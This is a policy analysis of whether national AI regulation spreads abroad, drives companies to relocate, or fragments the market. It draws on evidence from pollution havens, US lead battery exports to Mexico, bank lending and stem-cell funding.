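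The effects of testing before release are hard to confine to one market because the results apply to the model wherever people use it. If a developer learns from a test for European regulators that its model helps people make weapons, it also knows this about the version it sells in Brazil. If it fixed only the European version, it would be knowingly selling a dangerous one elsewhere. In medicine, the cost of testing also discourages manufacturers from making separate versions for different markets. Studies of safety and effectiveness are a large part of the cost of developing a new device, so manufacturers avoid changes that would require them to repeat the studies.

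Once a developer publishes a safety framework, which describes how it will assess and limit severe dangers, people in every country can read it and complain if the developer ignores it. The developer could limit its promises to one market, but if it has already changed how it decides whether to launch a product, applying the same procedure elsewhere should be fairly cheap. Staff for human oversight and monitoring cost more as the number of customers grows, so a developer is less likely to extend those measures worldwide.

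Companies can easily limit labels and interface features to one market. For example, a website can show only European visitors a notice that they are talking to a chatbot. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that companies could satisfy regulators by checking a visitor's internet address or using a European app store. These methods also make it cheap to block Europeans altogether.

It is harder to tell whether rules about how a model behaves will raise standards elsewhere. If a developer can meet them by fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) or by filtering the model's answers, it can cheaply make separate versions for different markets late in development. It might then leave the safeguard out where the rules don't apply.

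A rule's own requirements can also limit its spread. The draft AI Act required high-risk systems to account for where people would use them. Regulators could have read this as requiring training only on European data, and companies might have hesitated to sell the resulting systems abroad.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung expected

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft and EU lawmakers were debating whether it should cover general-purpose models. They expected companies to apply only parts of the Act worldwide.

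| AI product or rule | Would companies apply the EU rule elsewhere? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Likely, if the Act adds new requirements | Makers usually sell one device worldwide |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Compliance may require changes during training |
| Tools for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Buyers may see compliance as a sign of quality, but it could also worsen performance |
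| Legal tools and biometric categorisation | Perhaps | These uses are contentious, so the EU standard may become a mark of trust |
| Credit scoring and most government uses | Unlikely | National or regional suppliers dominate |
| Chatbot labels | Likely for some | Labels are cheap everywhere, but also cheap to confine |
| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | Companies can keep selling where the use is legal |

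The European Commission estimated that only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market would count as high-risk, so even a strong effect on those systems would leave most AI products unchanged. It also estimated that the rules would add costs equal to 6 to 10 percent of the investment in a high-risk system, which is low enough to suggest that most large firms would stay in the EU market. An earlier study for the Commission had put the cost as high as 17 percent.

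Siegmann and Anderljung also described four ways the Act might lead other governments to copy it. A government might think it a good law, or it might encounter the Act's ideas in international negotiations and standards bodies. Companies that already comply might lobby for the same rules at home, as in the California effect. The EU could also use trade terms as pressure. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act's requirements for high-risk systems might become the model for responsible development, and that this could be its most important influence. They were less confident about lobbying. It is a common way for American rules to spread, but researchers had demonstrated it for only one EU regulation, a voluntary scheme for environmental management.

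These predictions were based on incentives and on older laws, such as the EU's privacy law, and were made before companies had to respond to the AI Act. The prediction about general-purpose models, which matters most for risky development, was among the most conditional. It depended on whether the final Act would cover those models, which it does, and on whether developers would have to comply during training or could add a fix afterwards.

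### The objection that products differ too much

In the 2022 Brookings article *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler expects a much patchier effect than European politicians promised. He thinks it will be strongest for AI inside products such as medical devices and industrial robots, because varying their production lines is expensive. Even there, international standards bodies, foreign companies and foreign governments help write the technical details, so the standards that spread may be a compromise among all of them.

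For AI that makes decisions about people, Engler distinguishes platforms from local software. LinkedIn's recommendations draw on one worldwide network of users, so its owner, Microsoft, would struggle to apply European rules to them only in Europe. A firm that builds hiring tools for individual employers already makes a different model for each job or region. It might keep automatic records everywhere, because the record-keeping software is easy to reuse, but skip the careful data cleaning and human oversight outside Europe.

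Engler expects websites to label their chatbots worldwide because the change is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung are less sure, since showing the label only to Europeans is trivial too. Either option would cost a company almost nothing, so a small worry about reputation could decide which one it chooses.

Supporters of the Brussels effect can accept most of this, because Bradford's last condition already implies that products will differ. They can also reply that even local software often depends on a few large developers. Almada and Radu point out that most AI providers build on these developers' components or finished models, and a small firm can't make a European edition of a model it only accesses through another company. If the large developer changes its model to comply with the Act, hiring tools in countries with no AI law may change too. This reply works only if the developer changes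 the model itself, because a filter switched on only for European customers would do nothing for customers elsewhere. Engler was also writing about the draft's rules on products, services and chatbots, so his conclusions may not apply to the Act's later rules for general-purpose models.

### The objection that weaknesses spread too

Almada and Radu agree that a limited Brussels effect is likely but think it could do damage. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power, and it based the AI Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market. The Act therefore treats AI largely as a product that must be safe. It defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. That definition suits a machine that may injure its operator, but it suits fundamental rights less well, because some harms to rights are hard to measure and others build up from many small acts. For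 example, if a hundred employers use the same hiring tool and each turns away slightly too many older applicants, each employer does little harm, but an older worker may be rejected by all of them.

If companies apply the EU's AI Act worldwide, people elsewhere may assume that a compliant system respects their rights. Governments with few technical experts may copy the law, including its weaknesses. Almada and Radu also fear that the EU's influence will crowd out better rules. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, was drafting an AI treaty that could have filled some of the gaps. Almada and Radu argue that the EU used the negotiations to bring the treaty closer to the Act.

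Other countries don't share the EU's limits on what it may legislate, as Almada and Radu acknowledge. They can copy the AI Act and add rights given directly to individuals, as Brazil's draft AI law did. Copying the Act hurts a country that would have written a better law, but a country with no AI rules probably gains even from an imperfect one.

A product safety approach may suit dangers such as help with biological weapons better than it suits discrimination, because the main concern is how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be. But a country that copied the Act word for word would also copy its exemption for most work before release, and a developer that sold only compliant models in every country could still take the same risks in its laboratory.

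## The view that companies stay put, split their products and hold some back

A third view is that most AI companies stay where they are, because moving would cost them far more than complying with strict rules. On this view, they also sell different versions in different countries, so one country's rules don't change what they sell elsewhere, and they keep some products out of the strictest countries. The case for it combines an argument about why companies locate where they do with a model of how companies and governments respond to each other.

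### Why rules may have little effect on location

The World Bank made the argument about pollution in its *World Development Report* for 2020, concluding that strict regulation had not led polluting industries to move to laxer countries on a large scale. Falling trade costs and tighter rules could have driven polluters to poor countries, it said, "but this has not happened". The usual explanation is that dirty industries depend on particular places, with paper mills near forests and cement works near customers, and that environmental compliance is a small part of their costs. An article on VoxEU, where economists summarise their research, quotes the World Bank and disputes its conclusion with a case from battery recycling.

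The World Bank's conclusion conflicts with the pollution haven hypothesis but leaves room for a modest pollution haven effect.

AI companies depend on money, chips and engineers, so a country with no AI law has little appeal for a frontier developer if it also has no spare chips. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to an article by The Next Web (2026) on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train large models, and China had 15 percent. Most countries can't train or host a frontier model, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out.

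These figures show where the industry is but not why. The United States also had light rules while the industry grew, so supporters of the relocation view could partly credit those rules for the growth. California is a weak counterexample. It attracted $218 billion of the 2025 investment and now has one of the strictest laws on frontier models, but that law, SB 53, only took effect in January 2026, and developers may not escape it by moving to another state.

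Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that strict digital rules are not the reason the EU lags behind the United States in technology. European startups can often raise their first money at home but need American investors later. European bankruptcy law punishes failure more heavily than American law does, and a company expanding across Europe faces new languages and national laws. The United States also attracts more talent from abroad, and Bradford cites a finding that 55 percent of American billion-dollar companies have an immigrant founder. Bradford also named the Brussels effect, so her work supports two of the three views.

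However, several of Bradford's explanations are about law, including bankruptcy, employment and immigration law. She argues that digital rules matter less than these other laws, which is a narrower claim than saying that law matters little. She also compares two economies that differ in many ways, so this can't show how many startups would have stayed in Europe under lighter digital rules.

Frontier developers may be unable to leave the United States. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could block a departure without asking Congress. Export controls would stop the company from moving its chips abroad, and emergency powers would stop it from moving its money and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. Redwood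 Research concludes that these companies can't use the threat of leaving as leverage.

Companies may also have nowhere suitable to move. Readers discussing *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* on the forum LessWrong noted that venture capital investment in 2025 was $340 billion in the United States but only $58 billion in Europe.

Redwood Research's argument depends on American control of chips and banking. The British government has no comparable power over a laboratory in London, and the argument doesn't rule out a company moving from California to Texas.

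Infrastructure can also push computing abroad. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) estimates that 10 to 15 percent of the world's data-centre capacity will still face delays in getting power in 2030, even if countries improve their energy systems. Placing the computing elsewhere could bring more than 95 percent of the delayed capacity online by then, though the estimate does not account for data security concerns. Tax also matters. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) lists fiscal incentives, along with energy and cooling, among the reasons data centres cluster in states such as Virginia and Texas. A lot of AI computing could therefore move for reasons that have little to do with safety rules.

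Moving its computing abroad may not free a company from its home government either. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviews 775 data centres outside the United States. American companies operate about 48 percent of them by value. This may give the US government a way to regulate what happens inside those centres, although it would probably have to negotiate with the host countries.

All of this describes companies that need large human workforces. If Inference Magazine is right that AI agents will loosen companies' ties to particular places, differences between countries' rules could come to matter more than they do now.

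### One government and its companies

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) model the responses to a new rule as a game. They start with a single government that takes the rest of the world as given.

If the government decides to regulate, it normally begins with rules on conduct inside the country, because its own courts and inspectors can enforce them cheaply.

Companies facing a strict national rule comply, withdraw from the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while still hoping to serve customers in the country. Lancieri and colleagues call this last response "evasion", although it may be lawful. It is hard for a carmaker, because customs officers can stop cars at the border, and much easier for a company that delivers its product over the internet. For example, Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use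 defence. Europeans could use the service, but European copyright law didn't cover scanning done in America.

The government then decides whether to tolerate the move or extend its rule to conduct abroad. After a court held that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018. Under the act, American companies must hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it.

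A company that expects the government to extend the rule may not bother to move. Suppose moving costs $20 million and saves $30 million, but saves nothing if the government later extends the rule. The company can expect to gain from moving only if it thinks the chance of an extension is below one in three. Lancieri and colleagues think such expectations partly explain why even digital companies rarely relocate in response to a new rule.

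The game can go through several rounds before it settles into one of four outcomes:

1. The government doesn't regulate, because it sees little harm or because enforcement would cost too much.
2. Companies comply and adapt their products to the country.
3. Some companies comply and others escape the rule, and the government puts up with it.
4. Companies withdraw, as Google and Meta did from China.

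Complying everywhere is missing from this list because the game so far has only one regulating country.

In the model, companies stay put because they expect governments to extend their rules abroad, rather than because of chips and investors. If that is the reason, they should move when governments can't extend the rules. Copyright law normally stops at the border, and Lancieri and colleagues think it gives developers a reason to train outside the EU. But if developers stay mainly for chips and investors, copyright law shouldn't cause them to move much training.

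### Many governments

When several governments are involved, a company that moves can share its gains with the country that receives it. Ireland attracted technology firms with low taxes and light regulation, and the jobs and exports they brought encouraged it to go further. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. Governments also begin to care about how they compare with rivals, and some may write rules that favour their own companies or keep foreign ones out.

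Lancieri and colleagues see a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If each country's rules apply only within its borders, companies can do the regulated work wherever the rules are lightest. If every government extends its rules abroad, moving no longer helps, but companies must obey many sets of rules. They spend more on lawyers, make more versions of each product and lose some of the savings from operating at scale. A few may give up on some countries.

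Suppose one country requires developers to keep records of chatbot conversations for a year, and another requires them to delete the records within a month. No single policy satisfies both rules, so a developer has to handle the two countries differently or leave one of them. The Brussels effect works best when rules differ only in how much they demand, because a company can then satisfy them all by following the strictest one everywhere.

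Two things largely determine the outcome of the global game: how far governments disagree, and how much companies save by selling one product everywhere.

| Outcome | When it occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Adapting products is cheap and governments tolerate some arbitrage | Consumer protection, where similar goods carry different warranties |
| Harmonisation | Separate rules are costly and governments agree enough to align them | Competition authorities' reviews of international mergers |
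| Unilateral imposition (the Brussels effect) | Governments don't agree on a rule, but companies adopt the strict one to keep a single product | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after an EU rule |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the loss of scale | Rules on online content |

A government can impose its rules on other markets unilaterally only if other governments also don't object. No other government cared much whether iPhones kept their old connector, so Apple could follow the European rule everywhere. A government that thinks European AI rules handicap its own companies may try harder to resist them.

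### Why Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation

Lancieri and colleagues predict "strategic fragmentation" for AI. They expect governments to insist on their own rules for whatever they consider vital, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where they gain from it. The main reason is that governments increasingly treat AI leadership as a matter of national security. Some might even accept worse models at home to gain an advantage over rivals.

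Splitting the AI market also seems to harm users less than splitting a social network would. If Europe and America had separate social networks, people would lose touch with friends, but a European loses little if Americans use a different chatbot. The larger cost is in development, because a company that can't sell one model widely has fewer customers to pay for its training. Lancieri and colleagues expect allies to align some of their rules as this cost grows. The United States and Europe might align theirs while keeping China out.

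Companies are more likely to withhold products from small markets. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warns that companies may leave the UK market if Britain requires things they don't already do. Their customers may then look for other providers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that severe limits on access to AI would push people towards informal channels and providers outside Western rules. A country could then lose some influence over the AI its residents use, even if no developer had moved.

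### What would count against this view

Suppose the EU tightens its rules on general-purpose models. If the relocation view is right and the new rules depend on where the work happens, laboratories and training runs should leave Europe. If the Brussels effect is strong, Brazilians should soon be using the model that developers changed for Europeans. If the third view is right, the laboratories should stay, and Brazilians and Europeans should get different models, or the same one months apart. If American, European and Chinese rules diverged widely and the leading developers still sold one model, built to European rules, in all three places, that would be strong evidence against the third view.

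The forecast of strategic fragmentation is much harder to refute, because Lancieri and colleagues describe their four global outcomes as "not categorical or permanent" and expect many real regimes to be mixtures. An AI agreement between the US and the EU would count as cooperation within a bloc, and a quarrel between them as fragmentation. Only something close to worldwide harmonisation, or a Brussels effect across most of AI, would clearly contradict the forecast.

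The model also provides no way to measure its two main variables. Training a frontier model costs much less per customer when the model has many customers, which should favour harmonisation or the Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues judge that disagreement between governments will outweigh this. They may well be right, but their prediction rests more on their reading of politics than on the model.

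In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14179 rescinded several safety and transparency measures. Lancieri and colleagues treat the order as a step towards fragmentation, but also as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States. They add that the greatest risk is harmonisation on terms that suit the companies. This is again a problem for their account, because supporters of the relocation view could cite both such moves and weak common rules as evidence.

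Still, Lancieri and colleagues had drafted their forecast by December 2024, before most of the events that can test it. The American order of June 2026 that cut foreign nationals off from two of Anthropic's models is roughly what they had in mind, since a government put national security ahead of a company's worldwide sales. But the government ended the order within three weeks. Their forecast would be more useful if they had specified which rules will diverge and how many leading models will have separate regional versions by a given year.

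### Five disputed questions

The three views part on five questions.

1. Does regulated activity move abroad? The relocation view needs this to happen on a large scale. The other two can accept a little of it.
2. Do governments respond by weakening their rules? They might do so even if hardly any companies move. They might also copy strict rules, or write conflicting ones.
3. How mobile is AI? A finished model can cross a border in minutes, but a data centre and its power supply can't. A haven that only needs to run a copied model therefore requires much less than one that hopes to train a new frontier model.
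4. What happens to products in strict markets? The answer matters most for choosing between the Brussels effect and the third view.
5. Does displaced risk return? If the harm can cross borders, even one relocated training run could matter a great deal.

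## Does stricter regulation move activity abroad? Evidence from pollution, banking and stem-cell research

Since the early 1990s, economists have tested whether strict rules drive polluting industries abroad. Early studies found almost no effect. With better data, economists later found a pollution haven effect that is usually modest, but there is still little sign that dirty industry as a whole has moved to countries with weak rules. A few activities have moved a good deal, and battery recycling is the best-documented case.

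### Why early studies found so little

Adam Jaffe and colleagues surveyed the research in 1995 and found little or no evidence that strict environmental rules reduced a country's exports. Some researchers had even found higher net exports where rules were stricter. Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor (2021), in *Globalization and the Environment*, attribute much of this to method. Many early researchers compared industries or countries at a single point in time, which can easily hide a real effect.

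One reason is that governments may regulate industries more lightly when they already struggle against imports. Suppose a country's shoemakers are losing customers to foreign rivals, so the government exempts them from a strict rule on solvents. Its paper mills face no such competition and get a strict rule. A researcher would see many imports where the rules are lax and few where they are strict. That looks like the reverse of a pollution haven effect, even if the strict rule reduced the paper mills' sales somewhat.

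Strong exports can also lead to stricter rules, by making an industry grow and emit more. Natural resources also obscure the effect of regulation. A country with rich copper deposits will probably export copper, which is dirty to smelt, whatever its rules are.

Industry averages can also hide the effect. Many older studies measured strictness by what firms reported spending on pollution control. In an industry of ten equal plants, five might spend 1 percent of their sales on compliance and five dirtier ones 9 percent, for an average of 5 percent. If a new rule doubles compliance costs, the five dirtier plants might close and their customers buy from abroad. The remaining plants would then spend 2 percent, so the industry's average would fall from 5 percent to 2 percent while imports rose, making regulation look cheaper even though the rule had doubled each plant's costs.

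Comparing American states' AI laws would have the same problem. California's AI developers were there before the state passed its strict law, so the law can't have attracted them, and their presence is probably part of the reason the state passed it.

### What better data showed

Researchers made progress by following the same industries over many years, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a copper deposit. They also looked for instruments, which are factors that affect how strict a rule is but have no other influence on trade.

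Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor did both in a 2008 study of American trade. They based their instrument on where dirty industries were located across the states, since an industry surrounded by other polluters may face stricter rules for reasons unrelated to its own imports. They attributed only about 10 percent of the change in US trade with Canada and Mexico to changes in regulatory costs. Copeland and colleagues count this among the larger estimates.

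Data on individual firms allowed finer comparisons. Between 2004 and 2010, Canada phased in stricter air quality standards for particular industries in particular regions. This let Jevan Cherniwchan and Nouri Najjar compare exporters that faced the new rules with exporters that didn't. The rules cut the export revenue of the average firm that kept exporting by about 20 percent. *Does pollution affect exports* (2026) gives a similar figure for China, where regulations triggered by pollution lowered exports by 20 to 25 percent. These are big losses for the firms, but the lost orders haven't necessarily gone to producers in other countries, because customers may have bought less.

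Investment seems to respond less. Wolfgang Keller and Levinson found that higher pollution-control costs in an American state slightly reduced the foreign investment it received. Rema Hanna found that the US Clean Air Act led American multinationals to shift some production abroad. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021) point out in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* that this production did not go disproportionately to developing countries. Under the relocation view, companies should go where the rules are weakest.

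The European Union's emissions trading system makes companies hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Several research teams found that it had little or no effect on the net exports of the companies it covered. But most of their data came from years when permits were cheap, so this is weak evidence about what an expensive rule would do.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (2026), a systematic review and meta-analysis by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, reports that researchers who looked at actual outcomes found that investment relocated under both the European system and China's pilot schemes, but found mixed results for trade in goods. Both findings could hold if companies keep their old factories running and build new ones abroad, because trade figures would then barely change for years. An AI developer could likewise keep its existing laboratory and open its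 next one abroad.

Averages also hide large differences between industries. Economists measure carbon leakage as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, puts the median rate in manufacturing at around 3 percent but the average at 14 percent. A cut of 100 tonnes at home therefore typically adds about 3 tonnes abroad, but in a minority of cases it adds far more. The paper's highest rates are in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals. A small country that regulates AI alone may therefore have more reason to worry about leakage than the United States or the EU.

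Activity can also move within a country. In 1998 the Chinese government imposed stricter rules on 175 cities with severe sulphur dioxide pollution or acid rain. *Remove or redistribute* (Ma and Shi, 2022) compares 149 of these strict cities with 110 lax ones. Lax cities attracted more foreign investment in dirty industries when they had a higher density of strict cities around them. Investment in cleaner industries showed no such pattern, which makes it more likely that the rules were responsible. Pollution rose in the lax cities, and some of it drifted back to the strict ones.

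Ma and Shi had no data that followed individual investments from one city to another, so they can't prove that any particular factory moved. But the pattern is plausible, and researchers have also found displacement between regions of the United States. A company that moves to a nearby city keeps the same currency, language and national market, as does an AI developer that moves to another American state. Relocation is therefore a more realistic threat to a state law than to a national one.

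### Has dirty industry as a whole moved?

The pollution haven hypothesis is the much bigger claim that differences in rules determine where dirty industry ends up once trade is free. This seems plausible because dirty goods are traded more than clean ones. In 2009, about 22 percent of the output of the world's five dirtiest industries was traded internationally, compared with 5 percent for the five cleanest, according to Copeland and colleagues.

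To test the hypothesis, economists split changes in a country's pollution into three effects. Total pollution is each industry's output multiplied by its pollution per dollar of output, summed over all industries. It can change because the country produces more or less overall (the scale effect), because production shifts between dirty and clean industries (the composition effect), or because industries pollute more or less per dollar of output (the technique effect). If rich countries have sent their dirty industries abroad, the composition effect should account for much of the improvement in their air.

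Levinson did this calculation for American manufacturing between 1987 and 2001. Output grew by 24 percent while air pollution fell by about 25 percent, so factors other than the scale of output must have lowered pollution by about 49 percentage points.

| Effect | Contribution to the change in pollution, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Scale | +24 |
| Composition | −13 |
| Technique | −36 |
| Total | −25 |

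Imports could explain only about 4 of the 13 points from composition. Even if strict rules had caused all of those imports, which is unlikely, sending dirty production abroad would account for less than a tenth of the 49 points. Levinson calculated the technique effect as what remained after the other effects, so mistakes elsewhere in the calculation could have inflated it. He later used the government's own inventory of emissions and found broadly similar results.

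Changes in the mix of industries also had little effect on pollution in Canada and Europe. In a large international sample of cities, Werner Antweiler and colleagues found that trade's effect on the mix of industries slightly raised sulphur dioxide pollution in rich countries and lowered it in poor ones, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. An OECD study of the 1990s and 2000s, *Do environmental policies affect global value chains*, found that stricter policies had no significant effect on a country's overall trade in manufactured goods but had some effect on what it specialised in.

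Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker studied why pollution from American manufacturing fell. They built a model of firms that can reduce their pollution, trade or close, and ran it with different possible causes. Changes in trade made little difference. Stricter environmental policy, which roughly doubled the implicit price of polluting between 1990 and 2008, was enough to account for the fall, so most of the improvement came from firms complying with the rules.

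Standards can make an industry cleaner without making every factory cleaner. Najjar and Cherniwchan estimate that the Canadian standards explain 38 percent of the fall in manufacturing's pollution per dollar of output between 2004 and 2010. Most of that effect came from cleaner plants taking business from dirtier ones, which contributed 24 of the 38 percentage points, and from plant closures, which contributed almost 7. Changes inside the surviving plants contributed only 8. Some of the business that dirty plants lost stayed in Canada.

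Small composition effects don't rule out firms moving the dirtier stages of production abroad. If a carmaker starts importing metal parts it used to cast itself, it is still classified as a carmaker, so its lower emissions appear in the statistics as a cleaner technique. Cherniwchan found that after the North American Free Trade Agreement, American plants cut their emissions partly by importing goods that are relatively dirty to produce. Trade-related cuts of all kinds accounted for almost two-thirds of the fall in particulates and sulphur dioxide from US manufacturing between 1994 and 1998. This is hard to reconcile with Shapiro and Walker's result, and economists haven't settled how much offshoring contributes to the technique effect.

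An AI developer could similarly keep its laboratory at home and pay a foreign contractor to run its riskiest experiments. This wouldn't show up in counts of companies, employees or investment.

Rich countries can outsource a lot of pollution through trade even if regulation has little to do with where they buy goods, which also helps explain why the hypothesis remains tempting. The carbon dioxide embodied in their net imports rose from about 2.5 percent of world emissions in 1995 to just over 5.5 percent in 2008. It rose because they traded more overall and bought more from countries such as China, where making the same product released more pollution. Their imports hadn't shifted toward dirtier types of goods.

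Saleem and Gozgor (2025), in *Pollution havens or competitive advantage*, tested the pollution haven hypothesis with detailed industry data on South Asia's trade with OECD countries and rejected it. The region has the weak enforcement and rich foreign customers expected of a pollution haven, and they found that its exporters had built up an advantage in several polluting industries. But in a 2026 summary for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, they attribute the changes in dirty exports at least as much to other forces, such as rising demand and improvements in what the region's firms can make. Regulation may still have played some part.

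### Battery recycling in the United States and Mexico

Old car batteries supply most of the lead for new ones. Recycling plants melt the lead down, which can release toxic dust. In January 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) abruptly cut the permitted concentration of lead in the air from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.15, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. This gave Tanaka and colleagues an unusually clear test of whether stricter regulation moves activity abroad.

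They first checked whether the rule worked at home. Few monitors measured lead far from the plants that emitted it, so they compared areas near plants where lead had exceeded the new limit with areas near plants where it hadn't. In the first group, the rule lowered lead concentrations by 44 percent of their earlier average. Most of the affected plants were battery recyclers.

Some of those plants installed cleaner equipment, but many batteries went to Mexico. American exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test found a sudden change in the trend between May and August 2009, a few months after the new limit took effect.

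The timing matters because people had already argued about the cause. An official North American inquiry estimated that battery exports to Mexico rose by between 449 and 525 percent from 2004 to 2011, EcoAméricas reported in 2013. Campaigners criticised the inquiry for not directly linking the rise to differences in recycling standards. The car-parts maker Johnson Controls built a recycling plant in Mexico around 2004, which explains part of the early growth but can't explain the jump in 2009.

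In Mexico, value added (output minus the cost of materials) at battery recyclers grew by 62 percent between 2003 and 2008, slightly less than in comparable metal industries. Over the next five years it grew by 243 percent at the recyclers, while it fell by 2 percent in the comparable industries. Mexico's economic census takes place only every five years, so Tanaka and colleagues couldn't tell exactly when the faster growth began.

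They couldn't measure lead in the air near the Mexican plants either, because nobody monitored it systematically outside Mexico City. Instead, they looked at birth weights, comparing mothers who lived within two miles of a recycling plant with mothers who lived two to four miles away and gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. In hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly serve poorer families, the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kilograms had been 12.8 percent near the plants. The American rule raised it by 4.8 percentage points, or about 48 more underweight babies per 1,000 births.

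Tanaka and colleagues found no clear effect among mothers in private hospitals or other public hospitals. This could cast doubt on the result, since everybody near a plant breathes the same air, but they suggest that the poorer mothers were especially vulnerable and had less access to good care. The increase appeared in 2009 with no worsening trend beforehand, which is hard to explain without the batteries.

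The rule therefore did push dangerous work into a country with weaker protection, but most of the work stayed in the United States. American production of recycled lead fell by 13 percent between 2007 and 2014. Of the 15 recycling plants operating in 2007, 10 were still open at the end of 2014, and Johnson Controls announced a new one in South Carolina a few months after the rule took effect. Nobody had measured the rule's effect on American babies, so it is unknown whether the harm in Mexico exceeded the benefit to Americans.

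One estimate put the cost of compliance at $9.6 million a year for 14 plants, or less than $700,000 each on average, though complying would have been harder for older plants. This modest cost could shift so many batteries to Mexico partly because Mexico already had recycling plants, so dealers could send batteries there without anyone having to move a factory. Mexico was also the only poorer country available as a destination. Most countries belong to the Basel Convention, a treaty that bars them from trading hazardous waste with non-members unless they have a separate agreement. The United States hasn't ratified it and had such agreements only with Canada and Mexico.

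Battery recycling may be unusual because recyclers had both high pollution-control costs and materials that were easy to ship. Research by Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier, cited by Tanaka and colleagues, found that the industries that spend the most on controlling pollution tend to be the hardest to move. A cement works, for example, has high costs but can't move, while a clothing factory can move but would save little on pollution control. Writing for VoxEU, Tanaka and colleagues nevertheless predict that researchers will find the effect in other industries. They note that the recycling business moved elsewhere after China banned imports of 24 types of waste in 2018.

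### Banks and stem-cell researchers

Banking is closer to AI development than factory pollution is in one respect, since a large bank can shift risk between countries without moving equipment. Steven Ongena, Alexander Popov and Gregory Udell (2013), in *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, studied lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks whose home countries restricted their activities more tightly, or made them hold more capital, tended to have lower lending standards abroad. The pattern was stronger where supervisors at home were less effective.

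These are correlations, and strictness wasn't the only factor. Banks also had lower standards abroad when new competitors could easily enter their home market. But the study suggests a kind of arbitrage that a search for departing companies would miss, in which a bank keeps its headquarters in place and takes more risk through a foreign branch it already has. Similarly, an AI developer with research offices in several countries could assign a project restricted in one country to an office in another. If banking is a guide, how well the home regulator supervises the whole company may matter as much as how strict the rule is.

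Stem-cell research is a better guide to how scientists respond. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern used citations to measure American follow-on research and found it 35 to 40 percent below the level they would have expected without the policy.

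Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research then recovered. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery. The elite universities presumably found other funding more easily. Foreign collaboration let American scientists stay in the country and still take part in work that their own government wouldn't fund.

A limit on public funding is much weaker than a ban, so a ban might have driven more scientists abroad. A funding limit would also do little to frontier AI developers, who rely mainly on private investors. But the study suggests that a rule can reduce research at first, and that research may partly recover within a few years as people find ways around the rule. A government that judged an AI rule by its first two years could easily overestimate its lasting effect.

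### Which activities move

In ProMarket, Saleem and Gozgor treat mobility as the main condition for a strong pollution haven effect. They note that people generally consider technology and finance companies "footloose", or easy to move, unlike mining or construction companies. That label fits a software start-up better than a company that trains frontier models. Evidence from other fields suggests looking at particular activities instead of whole industries.

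| What makes movement more likely | Evidence | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complying costs more than moving | Batteries moved after a tenfold tightening, but cheap European carbon permits had little effect on trade | Rarely for paperwork, more plausibly for bans or long delays |
| Materials and products travel cheaply | Dealers could ship both used batteries and recycled lead | Yes, for data and finished models |
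| The work needs little fixed equipment | Steel and cement plants are hard to move | No for frontier training, yes for running or adapting small models |
| Somewhere else can already do the work | Mexico had recycling plants before 2009 | In few countries for frontier training, in many for smaller models |
| The company already operates abroad | Multinational banks took more risk in foreign lending | Yes, for large developers with foreign offices |
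| The strict country still lets the product in | The US lead limit applied to the air near plants, wherever the lead in a new battery came from | Yes under a location rule, no under a market-access rule |

Training a new frontier model, like making steel, seems harder to move abroad than recycling batteries. Removing a finished model's safeguards is easier to move, because it takes only a copy of the model and some rented chips. The small average effects in the pollution studies are therefore fairly reassuring about rules on frontier training, but much less so about rules on what people do with models they can already download.

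## Do governments weaken their rules to compete?

A study of 35 years of enforcement suggests that American states enforce pollution rules less strictly when competing states do the same. A wider review, which also covered labour, company law and finance, found that such races to the bottom are rare. Governments loosened some AI rules in 2025 and 2026 and tightened others. Fear of losing companies probably explains some of the loosening, but missed deadlines, lobbying and pressure from the US government explain much of it at least as well.

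### Telling a race from imitation

*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) argues that a regulatory race occurs only if firms move across borders because the rules differ and governments shape their rules to influence those moves. In the research it reviews, both conditions were rarely met. Much more often, each jurisdiction's internal politics shaped its rules, which therefore varied from place to place. Where rules converged, governments had usually agreed on a common standard or copied one another.

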